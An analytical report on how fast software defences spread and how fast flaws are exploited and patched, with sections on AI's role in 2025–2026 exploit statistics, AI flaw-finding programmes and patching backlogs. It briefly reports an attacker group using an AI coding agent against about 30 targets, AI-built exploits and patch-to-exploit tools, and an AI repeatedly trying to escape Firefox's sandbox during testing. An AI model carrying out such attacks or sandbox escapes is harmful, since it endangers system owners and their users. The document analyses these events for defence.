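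Prepared statements, the remedy for SQL injection, are about as old as the public threat. Java's standard tools for working with databases had included them since 1997, and a Phrack article described the attack in December 1998. MySQL, a database that many websites used, added them on 28 June 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a joint alert from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

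Almost 19 years after MySQL's release, a criminal group called Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through a widely used file-transfer product. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. CISA and the FBI said in their alert that specialists had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007. In 2023 SQL injection was still listed among the most dangerous and the most stubborn software weaknesses.

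Some programmers try to filter out dangerous input instead, but attackers often find a form that the filter misses. Others use prepared statements almost everywhere but forget one old page, which may be enough for an attacker. The company that makes the mistake also doesn't bear most of the losses. CISA and the FBI want software makers to choose programming tools that use prepared statements by default and to check every code change for commands that don't use them. This would protect new software better than asking each programmer to remember, but someone still has to find and rewrite the unsafe commands in old software.

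### How the lags compare

In the table, an asterisk marks a date that is uncertain or comes from later accounts rather than the original paper or release. Szekeres and colleagues listed canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation as the most widely deployed protections in 2013, so all three were probably in general use by then, possibly earlier.

| Attack and starting date | Defence | First answer | Adoption | General use |
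|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflows, November 1996 | Canaries | StackGuard, December 1997: 13 months | Microsoft's compiler, 2003*: 6 to 7 years | By 2013*: under 17 years |
| Stack overflows, November 1996 | Non-executable memory | Linux change, 1997*: about a year or less | Service Pack 2, August 2004: nearly 8 years | By 2013*: under 17 years |
| Code reuse, August 1997* | Address randomisation | PaX, 2001*: about 4 years | Windows Vista, 2007*: over 9 years | By 2013*: about 16 years |
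| Code reuse, August 1997* | Control-flow integrity | Research proposal, February 2005: 7 to 8 years | Windows, 2015*: about 18 years | No clear date |
| Stack overflows, November 1996 | Memory-safe language for operating systems | Rust, 2015*: 18 to 19 years | Android 12, 2021: about 25 years | Not reached |
| Fast worms, July 2001* | Firewall and safer settings | Windows XP, October 2001*: 3 months | Service Pack 2, August 2004: 3 years | No clear date |
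| SQL injection, December 1998* | Prepared statements | Java, 1997*: minus 1 to 2 years | MySQL, June 2004: 5½ years | Not reached by 2024: over 25 years |

The median time to adoption is about eight years, close to the nine years for tank cases where the adopting army was not fighting a major war. The similarity is suggestive at most, because several rows describe answers to the same attack and choosing different products would change the dates.

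Attack and defence alternated in the memory-corruption cases, much as armour and anti-armour weapons did. Non-executable memory led attackers to reuse existing code, randomisation led them to look for leaked addresses, and control-flow integrity gave them a reason to change data instead of the program's path. Attackers have found a way past each protection, but attacks have still become harder because defenders kept the earlier protections when they added new ones. Injecting instructions onto the stack, which was often enough in 1996, fails on an up-to-date desktop computer with the usual defences switched on. An attacker may now need one flaw to learn where the code is and another to take control.

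Android's move to Rust has brought a more lasting gain, because it keeps most memory-safety flaws out of new code. The response to the worms also brought a lasting improvement, although later outbreaks showed its limits. There was no comparable contest over SQL injection, because so many programs lacked prepared statements that attackers never had to find a way round them. Memory safety was in much the same position for the two decades before Rust, when operating-system developers knew how to prevent the flaws but would not accept the drawbacks of doing so.

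How much work a defence took to deploy seems to explain these outcomes better than how hard it was to invent. Microsoft could turn on a firewall for millions of people with one update, and a software maker could add canaries by recompiling. Prepared statements are simpler than either, but programmers have to use them in every relevant command. PointGuard, another defence from Cowan's team, ran fast enough but did not work properly with existing software, so the team abandoned it.

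Defenders can also lose ground when people adopt new equipment, as armies did when they neglected artillery skills between the wars. Jacobs and colleagues warn that modern graphics processors, which also run AI models, probably have memory errors like those of ordinary processors. Nvidia's graphics processors still lack basic protections that have been standard on ordinary processors for more than two decades.

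## How quickly are software flaws exploited, and what has AI changed?

Defences against whole classes of attack took years to spread, but attackers and defenders compete over a single flaw for days or weeks. The best-known measure of that race is the average number of days from a flaw's patch to its first known exploitation, calculated by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. The average covers flaws that attackers exploited in a given period, and the number of days is negative if exploitation came before the patch.

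| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives most of the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two. In *M-Trends 2026*, an introduction to Mandiant's annual report, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. Many attackers do, but the figure is an average and is easy to misread.

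### What a negative average means

Suppose attackers exploit five flaws in a year. They exploit four of them 3, 10, 20 and 30 days after the patch, and they use the fifth for 98 days before anyone patches it. The mean is

(3 + 10 + 20 + 30 − 98) ÷ 5 = −7 days,

the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. Yet the median is 10 days, and in four cases out of five the patch came first. One long-running zero-day has outweighed everything else.

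The mean time from patch to exploitation can also fall without any attacker getting faster, if zero-days make up a larger share of the exploited flaws. If attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and n-days an average of 30 days after it, the mean is 5 days in a year with equal numbers of each, but −5 days in a year with 70 percent zero-days.

A change in the mix of zero-days and n-days and a real increase in speed both contributed to the fall in exploitation time in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant studied 138 flaws exploited that year, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. Attackers also exploited the n-days faster than in earlier years. According to CPO Magazine, they exploited 12 percent of them within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. Only two of the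 41 went unexploited for more than six months, compared with at least a quarter of n-days in earlier years.

The later fall, from 5 days to −7, is harder to interpret because the samples are small. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, according to a news report in The Record (Greig, 2026). In a sample of that size, a single zero-day that spies had used for 18 months before the patch would lower the mean by more than four days. The dates are also provisional, because finding an earlier victim can move a flaw's first known exploitation back by months. Google warns that its zero-day counts may change too as investigators discover past incidents.

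A patch can still be useful for a flaw with a negative number. At least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, before the patches of late July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards. Mandiant's measure depends only on the first attack, so the flaw counts as a zero-day. An owner who patched promptly could still have kept out the three later groups, but the patch came too late for owners whom the earlier groups had already broken into.

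### Why other measures disagree

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median instead of a mean, and its result is very different. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, counts from the day a flaw appears in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to the earliest evidence that attackers have exploited it. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, also counts from publication, but stops when CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

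| Source | Type of average | Interval measured | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean | Patch to first known exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median | Publication to earliest evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median | Publication to CISA's listing | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |

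Estimates of the typical interval for 2025 were therefore minus a week, five days and four months. VulnCheck's figure is long partly because it includes old flaws that attackers have only just started to use. CISA's list is much more selective. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 newly listed flaws on its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Rapid7's figure also depends on how quickly CISA's staff work, so it could fall even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

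VulnCheck's more detailed figures don't show attackers getting faster with new flaws, even though all three series have been falling. In 2024, attackers had exploited 23.6 percent of VulnCheck's flaws on or before the day of publication, according to its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). The share rose to about 29 percent in 2025 and fell back to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in the latest period. The fall in the median from 120 days to 80 therefore seems to come mainly from flaws that were already more than a month old when attackers first used them.

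The most alarming figure comes from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker by Sergej Epp, which put the average time to exploit at under 20 hours in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cited the figure in a briefing on AI-enabled attacks. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* cautions that the data may be less relevant than they appear and refers readers to a critique by Anthony Jones.

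There are two reasons for caution. The briefing was about the time until a working exploit exists, which can be much shorter than the time until someone attacks with it. Mandiant found no known exploitation of 72 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit or demonstration. Averages for very recent flaws are also biased towards speed, because the slow cases haven't happened yet. A flaw published ten days ago can enter the data with an interval of one day or nine, but not 200. The average for any recent month will tend to rise as slower cases are added.

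Most flaws never enter these averages because they are never exploited. A common estimate is that attackers eventually exploit about 6 percent of published flaws. On that estimate, a company whose software contains 1,000 published flaws should expect attackers somewhere to use about 60 of them. A mean time to exploit of −7 days doesn't apply to the other 940, but nobody can tell in advance exactly which flaws will be exploited.

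Garrity gives a lower percentage. He divides the number of newly exploited flaws by the number of newly published ones, and this ratio fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. The ratio differs from the share of flaws that attackers will ever exploit, because exploitation often follows publication by months or years. It therefore drops whenever publications surge. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly published flaws rose 45 percent over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones rose 10 percent.

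### Most of the fall came before attackers had AI agents

Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit fell by 64 days between 2018–19 and 2024, and by six more in 2025. AI agents arrived too late to explain the first, much larger drop. In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws for rewards. In November 2025, when the mean had already been negative for a year, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack roughly 30 targets.

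Mandiant's investigators found attackers using AI in 2025. Some malicious programs queried a language model while running to help them avoid detection, and one that stole passwords looked for AI tools on the victim's computer and used them to search for valuable files. But Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures. Among intrusions where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, 32 percent began with an exploit and 11 percent with a phone call that tricked an employee.

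Attackers have also become faster in ways that do not depend on AI. Many criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) describes a similar change among Chinese espionage groups, which have become better at sharing new exploits with one another. That shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation, even if writing the exploit takes just as long.

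Nor did the falling mean reflect a steady increase in zero-days. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

deSouza, who runs Google's security products, thought in April 2026 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already largely vanished. The main worry had become how many exploits an organisation would have to deal with at once. If so, an average measured in days is a poor way to look for AI's influence, and counts of exploited flaws should be more informative.

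### Google's count for 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) compares statistics on the disclosure and exploitation of software flaws since the start of 2025, and separates the flaws that AI probably found from the rest. It concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited.

There is strong evidence that software flaws are being discovered faster. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, then reached 10,740 in August. The number had been growing for years, but much more slowly, with submissions to the US national vulnerability database rising by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. A few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the new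 disclosures.

Attackers also exploited more flaws, averaging 10.5 a month in 2025 and about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 total had reached 141 by August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, with a jump to 22 in August. By subtraction, n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about seven, so they account for most of the increase.

This change could make Mandiant's average rise in 2026. Zero-days fell from about 76 percent of Google's exploited flaws in 2025 to about 61 percent in 2026. With the invented intervals used earlier (20 days before the patch for zero-days and 30 days after it for n-days), that shift would move the mean from about −8 days to about −1. Attackers would seem to have slowed down even though they were exploiting far more flaws of both kinds.

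Google suggests that AI may have helped attackers with n-days in particular. A patch, a published description and a demonstration of a flaw all contain clues to how it works, and AI tools can analyse them quickly. But Google's counts alone can't confirm that AI helped. When disclosures double, attackers have more flaws to choose from and might exploit more of them even without AI. Security companies may also have become better at noticing attacks.

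VulnCheck's data are a further reason for doubt, because they show no increase in exploitation within a month of publication, where faster n-day attacks ought to show up. Some of the difference from Google's data comes from what each company counted. Google counted flaws disclosed and exploited within the same period, while VulnCheck included older ones and found many more, 495 in six months. A third of VulnCheck's were in website management systems, many of them in WordPress add-ons. These differences do not easily explain the lack of an increase, but VulnCheck's figures end in June, before the sharp rise Google recorded in August, so later data may bring the two closer together.

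The flaws that AI finds are somewhat more serious than others. Half of those that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Google rated 58 percent of the AI group medium risk and 39 percent low risk, compared with 28 and 69 percent of the other flaws. About 3 percent of each group had a higher rating, so the worst flaws were apparently no more common among AI's discoveries. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers' tendency to point their agents at critical systems. It also says that public data undercount AI's discoveries.

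Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws found with AI. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, of which 14, or 1.3 percent, are confirmed to have been exploited. The rate for all flaws is almost the same. Only one of the 14 came from Anthropic's programme with Claude Mythos Preview, from which he counted 126 published flaws. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence, although he expects to learn more as powerful models become widely available.

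These figures can show whether attackers benefit when defenders publish flaws they found with AI. They reveal almost nothing about the flaws attackers find with AI, because attackers don't publish their discoveries or credit the tool. When someone catches attackers using such a flaw, it enters the records as an ordinary zero-day.

Attackers can exploit a flaw even when a defender finds it first. An AI agent from Hacktron AI discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which organisations use to give technicians remote access to their computers. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more within seven days. The speed of the attacks does not show that the attackers used AI. The average of −7 days does not describe this case, because owners who patched within three days would have been ahead of the first group that Google observed.

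AI software has also given attackers new targets. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related products during 2026, over half of them in the frameworks that coordinate AI agents. Attackers had exploited only a handful, and Google had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure. VulnCheck, which counts more broadly, listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of the year. Attackers used those in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to steal passwords and access keys and to install programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

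### Exploits made with AI

Attackers have often been slow to exploit a flaw because the work was difficult. In 2023 they quickly exploited a flaw in a WordPress payment add-on after a simple exploit became available. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's security devices, although it drew immediate attention and people soon published exploits. Mandiant's analysts pointed out that the devices probably had non-executable memory and address randomisation, which made a reliable attack harder to build. AI could shorten such delays if it supplies the necessary skill cheaply.

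On 11 May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first known case of criminals developing a zero-day exploit with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit was for a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check many systems require besides a password. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but their own mistakes probably hindered them. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they released a patch.

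Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code was formatted like a textbook example and contained unusually detailed help text and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This evidence is circumstantial but fairly convincing, since a criminal has little reason to invent an official-looking score for a private tool. It also suggests that Google is more likely to catch careless users of AI, since a more careful criminal could remove these traces from the same exploit. The case therefore shows that criminals can use AI in this way, but not how often they do.

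Google believes its discovery may have prevented the planned attack. If it did, average times to exploit won't include this success for defence, because they cover only flaws that attackers used.

In November 2026 Google reported the more automated system described earlier, which turns patches into exploits. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, stresses the danger to organisations with unpatched software. The discovery makes Google's September explanation for the rise in n-days more plausible, because at least one group of attackers had built a tool for this purpose. How much of the rise such tools caused remains unknown. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promotes its defensive products, Google presents the finding as part of a shift towards autonomous attacks.

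The two discoveries would affect the statistics in opposite ways. More zero-days found with AI would push the mean time to exploit further below zero. A tool that works from patches can only produce n-day exploits, which would raise the mean because each has a time to exploit of zero or a small positive number. Such a tool could still do more damage, since an attacker can apply it to every patch a company releases without discovering a new flaw.

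### When a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, the open-source developer mentioned earlier, found that keeping a flaw's details private until a patch is ready may no longer be enough. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes him describing how he used his own AI agents to find an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. He could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch.

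Before AI agents, a vague hint about a software flaw was of limited use. Someone who heard that a program had a problem with how it handled compressed files might still have had to read thousands of lines of code. An agent can read that code, without searching the rest of the program, and test one suspicion after another until something works. Readers of Schneier's blog added that automated programs already watch public code for signs of security fixes, and that information leaks from developers' chat channels.

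Simon Willison, a software developer and writer on AI, concluded that such rapid discovery seems incompatible with the way open-source projects now keep flaws private. A project can't easily avoid giving hints, because it has to tell the people who will write and test the patch, and it often warns major users that an important update is coming. Even if the warning omits all technical details, an attacker who sees it learns which program to search and that it has a flaw.

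Madhavapeddy's was a single demonstration by an expert, so it does not show how often criminals do the same. An agent may also need much more than a rumour when the flaw is subtle or the code is secret. But the demonstration did not require privileged access to the most powerful models. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy used Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and complained that maintainers of small projects had no access to the restricted models that could help them most.

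Rumours also make time to exploit harder to measure. If an attacker learns of a flaw from a leaked discussion on Monday, exploits it on Tuesday and the patch comes out on Friday, Mandiant's method gives −3 days. It gives the same result for an attacker who discovered the flaw alone and used it that Tuesday. Defenders could have prevented the first attack by keeping the flaw secret or releasing the patch sooner, but analysts can't tell the two cases apart from the patch or publication date. To measure how fast attackers work with AI, they would need to count from the first public hint of the flaw, which few projects record.

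## How quickly are software flaws repaired, and what has AI changed?

Repairing a software flaw means finding it, confirming that it is real, writing a patch, releasing the patch and installing it on the affected machines. AI has made finding flaws much faster and has begun to help confirm them and write patches. It has done little so far for installation, which got slower in 2025 at the thousands of organisations studied by Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches.

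Writing a patch faster does not protect owners from attackers who learn of the flaw from the patch itself. Only faster installation does that. In the invented case of the file-sharing program, the company took 35 days to produce a patch, and half of the machines had it 30 days later. If an AI system had written the patch in a day, owners would have been safer from anyone who had already found the flaw. But the criminal who worked out the flaw from the patch could also have started 34 days sooner, and would have found just as many machines unpatched.

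### Finding flaws and confirming them

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In real software, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws by 22 May 2026, after scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 2 November the total for Mythos Preview and other Claude models was 37,966, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). These figures exclude flaws that Anthropic's partners find in their own products. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

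Confirming these candidates takes much longer. Six outside security firms reproduce each suspected flaw for Anthropic, judge how serious it is and write a report for the software's maintainers. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17 percent of the total, and judged 94.2 percent of those to be real. Anthropic calls this human work "the rate limiting step", and some confirmed flaws remain unreported because nobody has had time to report them. Anthropic also sends findings to maintainers without the outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 went out this way.

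The 94.2 percent rate can give too favourable an impression. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed. It also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers also considered the flaws less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings.

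Checking a wrong or exaggerated report can take a maintainer hours. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the results for 34 later reports that Anthropic sent to curl. The project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

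Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many from all sources and wants to save its volunteers' time. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws before a patch exists. Other projects have stopped paying for reports. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, attributes the closure of such reward programmes to backlogs of reports.

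Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, automated much of the checking. Its early experiments with AI produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a newer system, in which the model must build and run a test case to show that the suspected flaw causes a fault. The system also removes duplicates before engineers see the results. Mozilla had to adapt the system to Firefox's code and working methods, so a small project could not simply copy it.

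### Writing patches

The best controlled evidence on AI-written patches comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours, searching real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, based on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to six points, and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Late entries earned fewer points.

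Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some accounts, including the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, which came second, still give 77 and 61 percent. Those figures are based on the organisers' initial count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected.

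No single system necessarily did this well. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), reports "plausible" patches for 42 planted flaws. The organisers gave points for 31 of these, or 49 percent of the 63 planted flaws. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a plausible patch blocks the demonstrated attack and passes the program's tests but may still be incorrect, which is why the organisers also inspected patches by hand. They did not publish their reasons for each decision. If the 11 unrewarded patches were wrong, a careful maintainer would have rejected about a quarter of the patches that passed the automatic checks.

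The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semi-final a year earlier, when they patched 25 percent of the planted flaws. DARPA's cost figure of about $152 is per competition task, not per successful repair. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, although the money also paid for searching, duplicate patches and finding 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The teams also supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs and none in C.

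The contest was easier than ordinary software maintenance in some ways. The organisers supplied test programs that the systems could use to run the code, and the patches did not need a maintainer's approval. More recent models are stronger, but few of their patches passed the stricter test by Mierczuk and colleagues. AI can therefore write many patches within an hour, but a person still has to check any that are meant to fix serious flaws.

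Firefox illustrates how much human work repair still takes. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and other versions that month fixed a few dozen more found by the model. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days of work, since "every bug requires care and attention to properly fix".

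An earlier defence also saved Mozilla from having to write patches. Outside researchers had found several ways to escape the sandbox, the restricted part of the browser that handles web pages, by altering templates that other parts of the program relied on. Mozilla had then frozen the templates by default instead of fixing each route separately. Its logs show that the AI made many attempts to escape in the same way and that the frozen templates stopped them.

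Companies that repair their own code have an advantage over open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies being able to change their own code directly. In open-source software, whoever finds a flaw usually has to report it privately and wait for a volunteer to write the patch.

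### How many of the reported flaws have patches?

Anthropic's dashboard is the most detailed public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the totals for May, and Garrity recorded those for early September. An asterisk marks figures worked out from Garrity's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list of individual findings.

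| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Reported flaws with no known patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 94% |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,600* | 421 | about 84%* |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 88% |

Maintainers released more than 200 patches between early September and 2 November, slightly faster than over the summer. The share of reported flaws without a patch still rose, because Anthropic sent about 12 new reports for every patch. Patches cover an even smaller share of all the candidate flaws the model found. Mostly Serious reports that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of these candidates when Anthropic announced the model in April, and by November the figure was 1.7 percent. That percentage is less informative, because maintainers cannot patch flaws that nobody has reported to them.

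VulnCheck counts far fewer patches, 217, which is only 15 more than in September, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen compared the two counts and found that the 217 are the findings marked as fixed in the ledger, while the 629 also include fixes that maintainers released but the ledger did not mark as fixed. The larger number is a better measure of repairs, because a fix protects people whether or not the ledger is up to date. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people read the figures.

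In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the customary 90 days, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair software already had too much to do. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details.

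The first reason can now be tested, because the 90 days for every flaw reported by 22 May had ended by 20 August. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patches in total. Even if all of these had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, 74 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch. Google's Project Zero, a team of specialist researchers, says that makers fixed 96.9 percent of the flaws it found within its own 90-day limit, which it sometimes extends. Unannounced fixes may explain part of the difference. But a large part is probably because maintainers have too few people for the work, since some had asked Anthropic to slow down, and because they consider some flaws too minor to be urgent.

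Maintainers can fix most of the flaws reported to them when someone checks the reports first. Cornelißen's small AI-assisted service had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, checking each one and attaching evidence, and maintainers had fixed 80 percent of them. He averaged eight reports per project and Anthropic about seven and a half, so the number of reports does not by itself explain the different results. Cornelißen attributes the difference to the checking, but he may also have chosen more responsive projects, and he has an obvious interest in a comparison that favours his service.

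Anthropic's two-week average for patching serious flaws is easy to misread for a similar reason to the recent averages for time to exploit. It comes from the programme's first weeks and includes only flaws that already had a patch. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average will rise if the other 455 take months to patch, and it will never include any that nobody fixes.

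### Releasing patches

Software makers have begun to release security fixes faster and in larger batches. Firefox shortened its release cycle in September 2026 (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, had more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft expected the number of its patches to keep growing for some time.

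Counts of released fixes are hard to compare. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity. In April, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs into three entries in the CVE list, but it has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each internally found memory flaw. This kind of change can sharply increase the number of published flaws even if the software has no more flaws than before.

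A large batch of repairs does not necessarily mean much more work for the people who install it. Most Firefox users received the 271 repairs in Firefox 150 as one update, which the browser normally installs by itself. But an organisation with hundreds of products has to handle many separate updates, and a larger number of urgent flaws can easily overwhelm it.

### Installing them

Verizon's 2026 report has the broadest recent evidence on how quickly organisations install patches. It covers flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are among the most urgent to fix. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Some of the data came from the security companies Qualys, which contributed more than a billion repair records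 collected over four yearly reports (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), and Tenable (Tenable, 2026). Organisations that pay for such companies' services may well be better at patching than those that don't.

The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fully fixed. If they fully fixed only 26 percent, it cannot be a patch half-life, which is the time taken to fix half of all the flaws. The half-life across individual machines could be longer than 43 days, because most flaws were not fully fixed, or shorter, because a flaw patched on 999 of an organisation's 1,000 machines does not count as fully fixed.

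Organisations do not seem to have become less productive. The median organisation had 11 of these flaws to fix in the earlier year, and CIS reports that the number then rose by about half, which would make it 16 or 17. Multiplying by the shares that organisations fixed gives

11 × 38% ≈ 4 and 16.5 × 26% ≈ 4.

This is only a rough check, because it combines a median with an overall percentage. It suggests that a typical organisation fixed about as many urgent flaws as before and fell behind because it had more to fix. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers similarly attribute the rise in break-ins through software flaws more to organisations' difficulty keeping up with patching than to attackers' use of AI.

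### Fifty-nine days or four

WannaCry can help show how much faster installation would have to become. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017, and the attack began on 12 May, 59 days later. Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched machines receive a patch every 30 days. The 30 days are illustrative, not a measurement of how fast people patched Windows in 2017. The share of machines still open to attack after a given number of days is

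share unpatched = (1/2)^(days ÷ half-life).

After 59 days, the share of machines still unpatched is (1/2)^(59 ÷ 30), or 26 percent. The first group to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw took about four days after its disclosure in February 2026. If attackers strike four days after the patch, the share is (1/2)^(4 ÷ 30), or 91 percent. Out of 10,000 machines, about 9,100 would be open to attack instead of 2,600, even though their owners patched at the same speed.

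| Patch half-life | Unpatched on day 4 | Unpatched on day 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 91% | 26% |
| 14 days | 82% | 5% |
| 7 days | 67% | 0.3% |
| 2 days | 25% | Almost none |

The half-life would have to fall to about two days to bring the share of unpatched machines back to 26 percent by day 4. Cutting it from a month to a week would be a great improvement by present standards, but two-thirds of the machines would still be unpatched when the attack came.

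Real patching is less regular than this formula. Some machines update themselves within hours, while others never receive the patch, so the share of unpatched machines falls quickly at first and then levels off. The machines that stay unpatched may be the ones that matter most. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although most Windows users elsewhere escaped harm.

According to Murphy and Stone, about a month of the 59 days passed before the first public demonstration of an exploit, and the attack came about a month after that. The exploit had by then leaked from the National Security Agency, so the criminals did not have to invent it. An AI system that can build an exploit from a patch could remove most of the first month even without a leak. The second month depended on how soon somebody chose to attack, and it could shrink just as much if attackers had the exploit ready.

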